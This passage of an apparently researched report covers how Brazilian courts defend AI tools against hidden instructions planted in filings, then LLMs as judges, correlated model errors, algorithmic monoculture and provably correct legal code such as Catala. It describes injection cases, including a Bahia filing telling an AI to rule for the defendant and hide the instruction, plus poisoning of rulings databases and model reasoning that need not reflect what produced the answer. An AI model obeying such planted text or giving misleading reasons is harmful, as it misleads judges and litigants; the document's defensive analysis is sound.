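2. **Separate visible text from suspect text.** The software checks features such as type size, colour, contrast and position on the page. The model works mainly from text that a person would ordinarily see.
3. **Preserve and log the suspect text.** The system keeps the passage, its location and the reason for setting it aside, so that a person can examine it.
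4. **Fix the form of the output.** A summarising tool may fill in only certain fields, such as the facts, the requests and the disputed points, preferably with a page reference for each.
5. **Filter the output.** A separate program with fixed rules looks for things the tool should never produce, such as passwords, sealed information or, in a summary, words that grant a request.
6. **Certify detections in the case file.** The court records what the system found, where and when, and what the system did with it.
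7. **Test adversarially.** Testers attack the system on purpose, using documents with many kinds of hidden or misleading content.

Labelling text as untrusted helps, but the model may still follow instructions in it. Some courts recommend "defensive prompts", in which a judge begins by telling the model to ignore any instructions from the parties. One federal appeals court has developed a version with 11 guidelines, which Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026) adopts for that state's courts. Anyone can use such a prompt immediately with any chatbot, but it has the same weakness as labelling. The prompt is more text in the same sequence as the parties' instructions, so the model may still follow theirs.

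If the model detects a hidden instruction, the CIJMG's defensive prompt has it draft a section that imposes the maximum fine on the party responsible and reports the matter to the bar and prosecutors. Yet the CIJMG also advises judges to question the party before imposing this fine. This creates another danger, because after a false positive a judge would have a penalty ready to sign against someone who had not yet had a chance to explain. MiDAS also moved quickly from flagging people to punishing them.

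Separating the hidden text is a stronger defence because the instruction never reaches the model. Scanned documents complicate this defence because scanning software often places an invisible layer of text over the page image to make it searchable. A detector that treated all invisible text as an attack would flag many harmless files, so it has to check whether the invisible words match the visible ones.

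The CIJMG suggests filters that remove hidden text, but the CNJ objects to discarding it without a record. A court that deletes the text loses evidence of misconduct, and the other side may never learn of the attempt. Certifying the attempt lets the other side learn of it, and the STJ's president has ordered this for attempts found in that court.

The CNJ would prefer that a separate system prepare documents before any model reads them, and suggests that the judiciary's national data store could support this. One good system could protect many courts, but a fault in it could affect them all. If it mistook footnotes for suspect text because of their small type, every tool that depended on it would summarise files without their footnotes. A judge reading the summary might not notice the omission, much like the English judges whose files were missing documents. Staff could find the error by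 searching the log for legitimate text that the system had set aside.

### Why output filters and human readers can miss an attack

The CNJ calls output filters necessary but insufficient because they work well against only one of two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker wants the model to reveal something, such as a password or sealed information, which programmers can often define in advance and block. In the second, the attacker wants to change how the model handles the case, and the output may contain nothing a filter could recognise.

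For example, a bank might defend against a claim by arguing that the customer signed the contract and that the customer sued too late. If a hidden instruction makes the model leave out the second argument, the summary can still describe the first accurately, give the correct page, use neutral language and fill every required field. The summary breaks no fixed rule, but the judge may never consider the argument that should have decided the case.

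A human reader can miss the omission for the same reason. The CIJMG believes that a judge's staff will neutralise any injection that gets past the filters if they critically read everything the AI produces. That works for a strange sentence or an unsupported conclusion, but staff can notice a missing argument only if they also read the bank's filing, which takes the time the tool was supposed to save.

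The CNJ is more cautious and warns that human supervision can become a formality where courts handle large numbers of cases. A judge who works 1,760 hours a year and wants to clear 4,400 cases has an average of 24 minutes for each, including hearings. Judges have staff, and many cases need little work in a given year, but a judge with so little time might still leave a plausible summary unchecked. The CNJ therefore says that reviewers need training, page references, warnings about suspect passages and a record of what the system did.

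### What Resolution 615/2025 requires

The technical note proposes measures, while the rules are in CNJ Resolution 615/2025. AI may assist a Brazilian judge but may not decide a case alone, and a person must review its output. Article 10, which the Acre court's document reproduces, bans tools that do not allow human review or that leave users completely dependent on a result they cannot change. It also bans some uses even with review, such as ranking people by their behaviour or social situation to judge how plausible their claims are. A court that discovers it is using a banned tool must shut it down and record the reasons in Sinapses, the judiciary's national register of AI systems.

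The ban in Article 10 depends on whether review is possible, so a tool that produces an editable draft can comply even if judges rarely edit anything. The separate duty to review is harder to enforce, because a signature does not show how much the judge reviewed.

The CNJ divides its technical measures into three levels so that courts can introduce them gradually, because courts that had to do everything at once might run out of money or comply only on paper. The first level includes human supervision, logs and basic output controls, the second includes separating suspect text, and the third includes adversarial testing. A court at the first level would therefore rely heavily on human supervision and output controls, although the CNJ considers neither sufficient. Several courts already have tools that detect hidden text, so separating it could reasonably move to the first level.

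Adversarial audit, the CNJ's term for this deliberate testing, finds problems that ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss. If only one filing in 150,000 contains a hidden instruction, a random sample of 300 has a 0.2% chance of including one. Testers avoid this problem by creating their own malicious documents. The CNJ wants them to test the software that prepares documents as well as the model. It also wants them to adapt and repeat their attacks, because a short test can create false confidence.

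### How many attempts succeeded

The rate of one in 150,000 comes from the largest search so far, in which the STJ scanned nearly six million filings. Its software flagged 116. People confirmed that 40 of them contained hidden instructions, according to Veja. If staff have finished checking the rest, about two-thirds of the flags were false, even though the software wrongly flagged only about one filing in 79,000. As in Michigan, when the offence is rare, even a filter that seldom flags innocent cases produces mostly false accusations, so the human check was essential.

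The 40 attempts are only those the STJ caught, so they don't show how many its software missed or whether any had already influenced a draft. Almost all publicly known cases have this limitation, because attempts usually come to light only when someone detects them. Nunes calls the known cases the tip of the iceberg, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how many attempts go undetected.

Hidden text can go undetected for a while. In addition to the 2025 filing in São Paulo, *Advogado é flagrado usando comando secreto para tentar manipular decisão do TJBA* (Novais, 2026) describes a criminal case in Bahia. The defence had filed a hidden instruction with the trial court, but a drafting tool with a built-in detector found it only on appeal. The text asked for a decision in the defendant's favour and told the AI to keep the instruction secret. The trial court may not have used AI on the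 document, in which case the instruction had no effect there.

Courts could estimate how many attempts they miss by running two different detectors on the same filings. Suppose the first finds 40 attempts, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second detector has found half of the first one's 40. If it also finds half of all attempts, the total is about 60:

total ≈ (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

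The two lists contain 50 different attempts, so about 10 have escaped both detectors, assuming the detectors miss attempts independently. If both mainly look for white text, they will miss the same cleverer attacks and the estimate will be too low.

A detector for hidden text will also miss attacks that don't need hidden text. Nunes describes attackers who test thousands of word combinations to find those most likely to produce the answer they want, a technique related to laboratory attacks on language models that act as judges. An attacker could also plant material in a database of past rulings that the tool searches.

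To find out whether a detected instruction worked, a court could run the same tool on the filing with and without the hidden passage, repeating each version many times because a language model's answers vary. If the bank's second argument appeared in 48 of 50 summaries made without the passage and only 10 of 50 made with it, the instruction would clearly have worked. The CNJ recommends keeping the document, the model version, the court's own instructions and the settings after an incident, which would make such a comparison possible. Courts have mostly announced detections and fines instead, which do not show whether the attacks had any effect.

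Hidden instructions could be harder to detect in a benefits office. In Ibirité, the bank's lawyers read the appeal closely because they wanted to defeat it. Most benefit claims have no opposing lawyer, so if an agency's software misses a hidden instruction in a medical report, there may be no one with a reason to look for it.

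## Language models as judges, and whether several models can check one another

Brazil requires a person to review what a court's AI tool produces, but its National Council of Justice doubts that people with heavy caseloads will check much. Having two more models decide the same case and taking the majority answer would cost less, but whether that would work depends on how well models decide cases and how often they make the same mistakes.

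### Models and judges on the same cases

Researchers can compare models with judges by giving a model a case that judges have already decided in an experiment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that an earlier team had given to 31 American federal judges. The earlier team created four versions of the case by varying how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

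Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had decided the same way, while judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several wordings of their instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it applies the legal rule and ignores everything else about the case.

*Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up study, tested GPT-5 on a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in an experiment by Klerman and Spamann. The court had to choose which state's law applied. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the design. A Wyoming court must follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies a looser standard, which Klerman and Spamann took to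 require the law of the state where both parties lived. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time, while human judges did so in 52% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50%, no better than chance. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so a good result for one version is little evidence that another from the same company will do well. A court would have to test its tool again after every update.

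The judges' 52% is not simply an error rate, because a standard leaves room for discretion. Posner and Saran think some judges departed from the expected answer to avoid an unjust result. That explains less in Wyoming, where the rule is fixed. Posner also says the judges made some factual and legal mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture he gave in April 2026.

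*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The researchers gave short written cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the answers with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People weighed the legal rule against the justice of the individual case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would do instead of deciding themselves, but still far more rigid than people.

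The three models came from different companies but were rigid in the same way. A one-sentence instruction was also enough to move them from one extreme to the other. In an agency, whoever writes that instruction influences every decision, and a badly written one introduces the same fault into every model that receives it, even if the models are unrelated. If officials had told a formalist model that averaged income was the legal test for a debt, it would presumably have produced the Robodebt demands without flagging a problem.

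The models' answers also varied far less than people's. This would reduce the kind of lottery seen in American asylum cases, but low variation is easy to mistake for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares criminal sentences chosen by language models with those chosen by judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the researchers suggest that well-instructed models can therefore sentence more accurately.

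This benchmark, the judges' average, can hide a bias that the judges share. In an invented example, five judges sentence the same offender to 18, 24, 30, 36 and 42 months, and a model gives 30, which is their average. If the right sentence is 24 months, the judges are wrong by 8.4 months on average and the model by 6. But if the model treats every similar offender the same way, all of them serve six months too long, whereas with the judges one offender in five gets the right sentence and another gets one that is too short. The model removes the variation between judges but keeps their average bias of six months, which the benchmark cannot reveal because it contains the same bias.

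### What these experiments leave out

In all of these experiments the researchers supplied the facts. Nobody had to decide whether a payslip was genuine, whether a witness was lying or whether a medical report was missing from the file. Many benefit claims depend on such questions. MiDAS, for example, mostly failed at finding out what claimants had earned and intended.

A perfect score on many versions of the accident case shows only that the model handles that one dispute reliably. A benefits office applies hundreds of rules, some of which conflict or have gaps. Even if a model answered 100 unrelated legal questions correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 3,000 wrong decisions in 100,000 cases.

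No one in these experiments tried to cheat, either. A 2026 survey of security in "LLM-as-a-judge" systems, in which a language model scores or chooses between texts, treats deliberate manipulation of the verdict as a separate and serious problem. Formalism might even help an attacker. A model that follows its instructions strictly is harder to sway with a sad story, but it could also obey an instruction that a lawyer hides in an appeal, as lawyers in Brazil have done.

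A model's written reasons are only of limited help to someone checking its decision. Posner pointed out in his lecture that a model can produce a plausible legal argument that isn't what led to its answer. Human judges also give official reasons that differ from their real ones, and models learn from those official reasons. A reviewer who finds the argument convincing has checked that the result can be defended, but not that the model considered the right evidence.

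### Three judges with a common blind spot

Redundancy could catch some of these errors if the second and third models do not repeat them. Suppose three models decide every case, each is wrong in 10% of cases, and the agency takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. In 100,000 cases, it would prevent 7,200 of the 10,000 wrong decisions that one model would make.

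Now suppose that 6% of cases fool all three models, perhaps because the claimants have an unusual pattern of earnings that the models all misread. Each model still errs in 10% of cases overall, so in the remaining 94% it must err at a rate of 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4.3%. If errors in those remaining cases are independent, the majority is wrong in

0.06 + 0.94 × (3 × 0.043² × 0.957 + 0.043³) ≈ 0.065

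or about 6.5% of cases. Voting now prevents only about 3,500 wrong decisions instead of 7,200, although each model is exactly as accurate as before.

Adding more models would not solve this, because the majority will still be wrong in every case that fools all of them. With nine independent models, the majority would be wrong in about 0.09% of cases, but with the common blind spot it would still be wrong in 6.0%.

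An agency could instead send every split decision to a human reviewer. With independent errors, the three models would disagree in 27% of cases and all be wrong in 0.1%. With the blind spot, they would disagree in 11.5% of cases and all be wrong in 6.0%. Reviewers would have less than half as much work, and managers might take the greater agreement as a sign of quality. But about 6,000 wrong decisions in every 100,000 cases would go unreviewed, compared with 100 if the errors were independent.

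These figures describe ordinary cases. An attacker looks for a document that all three models misjudge and then submits it many times, so a deliberate attack could fool all three more than 6% of the time.

### How often separate systems fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. They calculated the benefit by assuming that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

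Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from one specification but did not cooperate. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on two of those inputs eight failed. This was far more than chance would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected with 99% confidence the assumption that the versions failed independently.

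The students had not copied one another, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and several students went wrong in the same places. The same could easily happen in benefits law, where any system can handle a claimant with one steady job but all of them struggle with a claimant who has three irregular ones. Extra versions may still be useful, but the experiment showed that nobody can calculate their value by multiplying the failure rates together.

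Language models have more in common than those students' programs did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

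This is a problem for an agency choosing a panel of models, because the ones it would most like to use are also the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes. The 60% figure can't be applied directly to the worked example, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the only possible decisions are to grant or refuse a claim, two wrong models always agree, so the relevant figure is how often both are wrong.

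Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. If one model drafts a decision and another checks it, a checker with the same misconceptions may therefore approve a bad draft more readily than a good draft from a model that reasons differently. Both papers mainly used general test questions, so they don't show how strongly errors overlap in areas such as unemployment claims.

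Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask when several models trained on the same data can avoid all failing on the same cases. Their analysis is mathematical and they did not test real language models, but they distinguish two causes of error. Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from, and retraining with new random numbers can produce a model that gets the case right. Other errors come from the data, and retraining on the same data will not help much with those.

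Their example of a fault in the data is a small group of qualified people who happen to be absent from it. Suppose one claimant in 10,000 has some rare but valid kind of entitlement. A random training set of 10,000 past cases has about a 37% chance of including nobody like that:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

Every model trained on that set may then refuse these claimants and still score very well overall. Reducing the chance of missing such a group to 1% would take about 46,000 cases. Training each model on a separate sample also helps, since a group missing from one sample may appear in another, but this requires more data.

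The same distinction applies, less exactly, when an agency asks one chatbot the same question three times. Taking the majority answer will remove some of the random variation. But if the chatbot misinterprets the statute, all three answers will probably contain the same error, and the agency will have paid for two extra answers that don't help detect it.

Before relying on a panel, an agency can measure how often the models' errors overlap. It could run all three models on 1,000 cases in which experienced examiners have established the right answer from fresh evidence. If each model is wrong about 100 times and the errors are independent, all three should be wrong together in about one case. In the example with the blind spot, they would be wrong together in about 60.

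The agency could also use the result to decide where to look for a better checker. A small hand-written program that tests one legal condition may be much less capable than a second language model but more useful as a check, because it fails on different cases. In Michigan, a phone call to an employer would have caught errors that rereading the wage records could not.

### The monoculture debate

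Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied a related problem called "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. They mostly study what happens when many employers or lenders who used to judge applicants separately all adopt the same algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a rare disaster in which it fails for everyone, and even when it is better than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. Human evaluators make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firm that goes second hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

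The theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top candidate must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival chose less accurately, since a good candidate is then more likely to remain. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if both kept their human evaluators.

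Suppose a committee has to hire two people. It ranks the candidates and hires the first. It can then hire the second person on the same list, or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. The new ranking is no more accurate than the old one, but it is a second opinion, so it may not repeat a mistake that put a weak candidate second. Two firms that use the same algorithm get no second opinion, like a committee that makes both hires from its first list.

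Suppose two firms hire from three candidates, two about equally good and one unsuitable. Each pair in the wrong order makes a human evaluator's ranking half as likely, and makes the algorithm's ranking 0.465 times as likely. The human evaluator then puts the unsuitable candidate first 14.3% of the time, and the algorithm does so 12.9% of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, 1,000 rounds of hiring produce about 1,595 good hires out of 2,000, compared with about 1,599 if both use people. In this example, the paradox reduces the number of good hires by only about four, and a somewhat better algorithm would remove it.

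Kleinberg and Raghavan looked at the quality of the people hired. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people turned away. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker a person deals with fails that person, and measure it with a ratio:

observed rate of systemic failure ÷ rate expected if failures were independent

A ratio of 1 means that the same people fail everywhere only as often as expected by chance. In the worked example with three models, all three would be wrong in 0.1% of cases if their errors were independent, but they are wrong together in 6.0%, so the ratio is about 60.

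Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise this ratio. Using credit and census data, they trained models for different tasks either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same population. Sharing records generally but not always raised the ratio, while the models' accuracy stayed almost the same, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the change. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group discrimination could also miss it.

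Sharing a large pre-trained model gave mixed results. In tests with photographs, models built separately from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This is possibly because the shared model had learned from a much wider range of images, which kept the adapted versions from picking up the quirks of one small collection. With text, the overlap in failures depended on how the researchers adapted the shared model, and it was highest when they left that model unchanged and trained only a simple final step on top. Two tools built on one language model may therefore not fail together, but an agency should not assume that products with different names make different errors.

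### The case for sharing an algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the dangers of algorithmic monoculture are smaller than critics suppose. They mainly dispute the claim that a shared algorithm keeps more people from getting jobs. The paper partly reassesses Raghavan's own work, since he co-wrote the 2021 theorem.

They reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, 10 people will be left out whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate whom one firm rejects can still get the next job, because the people ranked higher have already been hired. With three candidates and two jobs, any given candidate misses out under two of the six possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, a third either way. A shared algorithm changes who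 is left out, and it could exclude a whole social group if it were extremely biased. But separate algorithms can also exclude a group that none of them ranks last.

Hedden and Raghavan see the loss of information as the more serious problem with replacing many separate evaluators with one algorithm. Together, the evaluators know more than any one of them does, so they tend to choose better people than a single algorithm of the same quality. Hedden and Raghavan propose combining the separate scores into one. They simulated 1,000 candidates whom firms could assess only imperfectly, and compared what happened when firms used separate assessments, a single shared assessment, or a shared average of all the separate ones. The shared average chose the best people, separate assessments came close behind, and the single shared assessment was worst. The simulation assumed independent errors, which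 they admit is unrealistic for both people and algorithms.

A shared algorithm that always picks whatever looks best so far may also stop learning, because it may never retry a good option that did badly early on by chance. Separate groups with separate information are less likely to all give up on the same option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, such groups identify the better of two options more often. They consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture, though they note that firms such as Google and Netflix deliberately try lower-ranked results to avoid the problem.

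### From many employers to one public authority

Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice and medicine to later work because those fields have a different structure. Public benefits do too, and their reply about exclusion does not apply there. They concede that separate algorithms would accept more people if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but object that this would require more jobs. A benefits office does work in roughly that way, because everyone who meets the legal conditions for unemployment benefit is entitled to it.

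Suppose 100,000 people have valid claims and each decider wrongly refuses 10% of them. With one decider, 10,000 people go without. If people could apply to three independent deciders and needed only one to accept, about 100 would still go without. The second and third decisions would correct the other 9,900 wrongful refusals without taking a place from anyone else. But invalid claims would get the same three chances. If each decider also wrongly accepts 10% of those, at least one would accept about 27% of them, so an agency could not simply let people keep applying until they were accepted.

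Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem also applies poorly to benefits decisions. The harm it describes arises because two firms compete for the same candidates, whereas paying one claimant does not usually stop an agency from paying another. The theorem fits better where places are limited, as in public housing. Its point about second opinions still applies to benefits, because an independent review can correct an error that reusing the same ranking would repeat.

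The ratio that Bommasani and colleagues use is always 1 for a single decision-maker, however badly it treats people, because there is no other decision-maker whose failures could overlap with its own. The ratio becomes useful again if the first decision-maker and the appeal body are counted as two. If each is wrong in 10% of cases, independently, and everyone appeals, 1% of people will still have a wrong decision after the appeal. If the appeal body uses a model with the blind spot from the earlier example, the figure is about 6.2%. In 100,000 cases, that is roughly 6,200 people instead of 1,000, even though the appeal body is as accurate on its own as before. An agency and the tribunal that hears its appeals therefore have good reason not to buy the same tool.

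Combining several assessments also suits public authorities, which may find it easier than rival firms would. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that rival firms could pool what they know, because someone would have to pay to collect it all, but an authority can require its own offices to contribute. Pooling also makes some kinds of cheating harder, because a trick that raises one score may leave the others unchanged, but pooling does not protect against a trick that works on every model in the pool.

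An agency that automatically refuses a certain kind of claim gets new evidence about whether such claims are valid only from the people who appeal. It cannot experiment as freely as Netflix, but it could get this evidence from random checks that include refused claims. Similar checks could have tracked fraud in Michigan.

Hedden and Raghavan also rely on competition to limit the damage. If every employer uses the same poor algorithm, a firm that looks elsewhere can hire the good people the others have overlooked, so a bad algorithm should lose users. But someone whose unemployment claim has been refused cannot take it to a rival agency, and an agency that wrongly refuses a claim loses no business and saves money in the short run.

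## French tax and benefit law as code that can be proved correct

An agency with no competitors has to look for its own errors. If its software follows hand-written rules, programmers can search those rules systematically for cases where they fail and prove some of their properties mathematically. Researchers in France have applied such methods to the law on income tax, family benefits and housing benefits.

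Ordinary programming faults can do great harm even when the law is clear. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) recall in *CUTECat* that more than half of Canada's civil servants had pay problems under the Phoenix payroll system. The government expected Phoenix to save C$70 million a year, but it caused C$2.2 billion in unplanned spending. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) report in *Catala* that French military pay involves 174 bonuses and supplements. After the software failed, some military families received three cents, or learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums.

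### A general rule and its scattered exceptions

Catala is a programming language for tax, benefits, pensions and other law that describes a calculation and leaves little to judgement. Statutes of this kind usually state a general rule first and add exceptions later, sometimes in a different legal code. Merigoux and colleagues use Section 121 of the US tax code as their main example. Someone who sells a home pays no tax on the gain if they owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The next paragraph caps this exemption at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and a later one cancels the exemption if the seller used it in the past two years.

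In most programming languages, the programmer lists the special cases first and the general rule last, which means gathering exceptions from all over the statute and rearranging them. The code then no longer resembles the statute, so it is hard for lawyers to check and for programmers to update when parliament amends an article.

Catala keeps the order of the statute by using default logic, in which a general conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. The program calculates each amount as follows:

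1. If no exception applies, the general rule gives the answer.
2. If exactly one exception applies, that exception gives the answer.
3. If two or more exceptions apply and nobody has ranked them, the program stops and reports a conflict.
4. If neither an exception nor the general rule applies, the program stops because the law provides no answer.

Suppose a law grants every household a heating allowance of €100 a month, and Article 2 raises it to €150 if the household's income is below €1,000. The programmer writes the first amount as the general rule and the second as an exception. Parliament later adds Article 40, which sets the allowance at €60 for households that share a home, and the programmer adds a second exception:

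⟨ income below €1,000 → €150, shares a home → €60 | everyone else → €100 ⟩

The law does not specify what a low-income household that shares a home should get. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer has to test one condition before the other, and that order determines what the household gets.

| Household | Code that tests income first | Code that tests sharing first | Catala |
|---|---|---|---|
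| €1,500, does not share | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| €800, does not share | €150 | €150 | €150 |
| €1,500, shares | €60 | €60 | €60 |
| €800, shares | €150 | €60 | Conflict between Articles 2 and 40 |

If 2,000 of 100,000 households are in the last row and Article 2 should prevail, the code that tests sharing first underpays them by a total of €180,000 a month without any error message. Catala stops and identifies the two conflicting rules. A lawyer can then decide which one prevails, and the programmer writes that decision into the code as an explicit priority. Catala reports a conflict even if both exceptions give the same amount, which is sensible because parliament might later change only one of them. But when Catala stops, the 2,000 households would get nothing until someone decided which rule prevails.

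### What the proof covers

Catala's compiler translates Catala code into common languages such as Python, and a fault in it could turn a correct rule into wrong payments for everyone. Merigoux and colleagues proved that one of the compiler's several steps is correct. That step, which they considered the most delicate, turns rules with exceptions into ordinary instructions. They wrote the proof in F*, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

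In simplified form, the theorem states that whenever the rules give a result, the translated instructions give the same one. If the heating rules give €150, so does the translation, and if they give a conflict, the translation stops with a conflict. This holds for every program and input that the theorem covers, whereas a test shows it only for the cases tried. The standard form of the theorem turned out to be false for Catala, contrary to the researchers' expectations, so they had to prove a different one.

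The proof leaves out some features of the language. The compiler contains its own version of the translation, about 100 lines long, which the researchers checked against the proved version by reading the two side by side. The other steps have no such proof, and they contained at least one fault. Goutagny and colleagues found that, for some inputs, the Python version of a program rounded numbers differently from Catala's reference version, and they supplied a correction.

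The proof also cannot show that the lawyers and programmers understood the statute. A mathematician can prove a program correct only against a precise specification, and a statute is ordinary prose. In Catala, the code the lawyers and programmers write is the specification. If they type €105 instead of €150, the proof still holds, and the agency underpays every low-income household by €45.

### Lawyers and programmers writing together

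Catala's main protection against misreading the law is its layout. Each article appears in the file with its code directly underneath, and a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. Merigoux and colleagues found that in French agencies, lawyers usually write a long description of the rules in plain language, and programmers then turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. Staff at one agency said that the descriptions were often unclear and that programmers spent hours on the phone asking what they meant.

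Writing the code together forces the pair to settle such questions. For Section 121, they had to state that two years means 730 days, and that the seller need not have owned the home and lived in it at the same time. They covered about 15% of the section in four two-hour sessions. The researchers believe a small team could put the whole US tax code into Catala within a few years. However, they base this on part of one section, and the team would also have to keep up with every amendment.

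The researchers also tested whether lawyers can check the code by reading it. Eighteen law students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before, read the code for the first paragraph of Section 121, in which the researchers had planted an error by reversing a comparison. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but five of the seven had missed the error. The researchers found this encouraging after such a short introduction, and the students did not know American tax law. Even so, running a few examples would probably have been a better check, because a reversed comparison often gives an obviously wrong answer.

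### An exception missing from an official calculator

Merigoux and colleagues wrote the whole French family-benefit calculation in Catala, covering 27 articles of the Social Security Code and executive orders. They ran test cases through both their program and the government's online simulator and found no differences in the results.

The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers could not compare results for them. They instead read its source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca, and found that it omitted Article L755-12, which exempts families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income limit. OpenFisca corrected the error after they reported it. The simulator only estimated what people might receive, but a family that saw too low a figure might never have applied.

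Comparing results had not revealed the omission, presumably because none of the test cases involved such a family. The second program helped because its writers had worked from the statute. If they had worked from OpenFisca's code, they would probably have left out the same article.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), which covers the rules on whether Korean firms count as small or medium-sized, identifies a weakness in this line of work. Earlier projects compared their code with an administration's own program, a calculator or other encoded rules. None used independent records of real outcomes across successive versions of a law. Such records could expose a misreading of the law that the compared programs share.

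### A new compiler for French income tax

The income tax rules were already in code, but few people understood it. The French tax authority, the DGFiP, had about 90,000 lines of rules in M, a language it designed in 1990, and another 35,000 lines in C, a general-purpose language. It published most of the M rules but kept the C code secret, fearing that taxpayers might attack it with malicious entries, so taxpayers could not reproduce their own tax bills.

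*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes Mlang, a new compiler for M, the French tax authority's programming language, and a small companion language to replace the C code used alongside M. The researchers needed more than a year to work out how M behaves, first by running test cases through the authority's online simulator and later by reading the authority's code at its offices. In M, an empty box on the tax form counts as zero in addition, but makes the whole result empty in multiplication. M also rounds positive numbers by adding 0.50005, instead of the usual 0.5, and dropping the fraction, so 2.49996 becomes 3. A replacement that followed the usual conventions could have changed some people's tax.

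Merigoux and colleagues used the proof checker Coq to prove that M is type-safe, meaning that every well-formed M program produces either a value or a defined error. Their description of the language therefore covers every case. The proof does not show that the computed tax is correct, so they also ran Mlang on 476 usable test cases that the authority's lawyers had written by hand, and all of them matched.

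They then used a fuzzer, a program that keeps altering inputs to reach parts of the code that earlier tests did not. It produced about 30,000 new cases, which they reduced to 275. These cases ran calculations that the lawyers' tests had never reached and exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

Matching the old system is a reasonable goal for a replacement, since people's taxes should not change just because the authority changes its software. But if the old code implements the tax law incorrectly, Mlang reproduces the error.

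The authority had approved the switch by 2020, and the researchers expected all French returns to go through Mlang within a few years. code.gouv.fr's *Mlang* lists the authority's own copy as a "Compiler for the M language, used to compute the income tax of French taxpayers". "Used" could describe either the language or the compiler, so the listing does not show whether the switch is complete. Catala is less established. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* mentions two proofs of concept, one with the tax authority and one with the national family-benefits fund. OCaml's *package catala* still describes Catala as a research project with an unstable compiler, so an agency would be wise to run it alongside an existing system before relying on it for payments.

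### Searching for cases that fail

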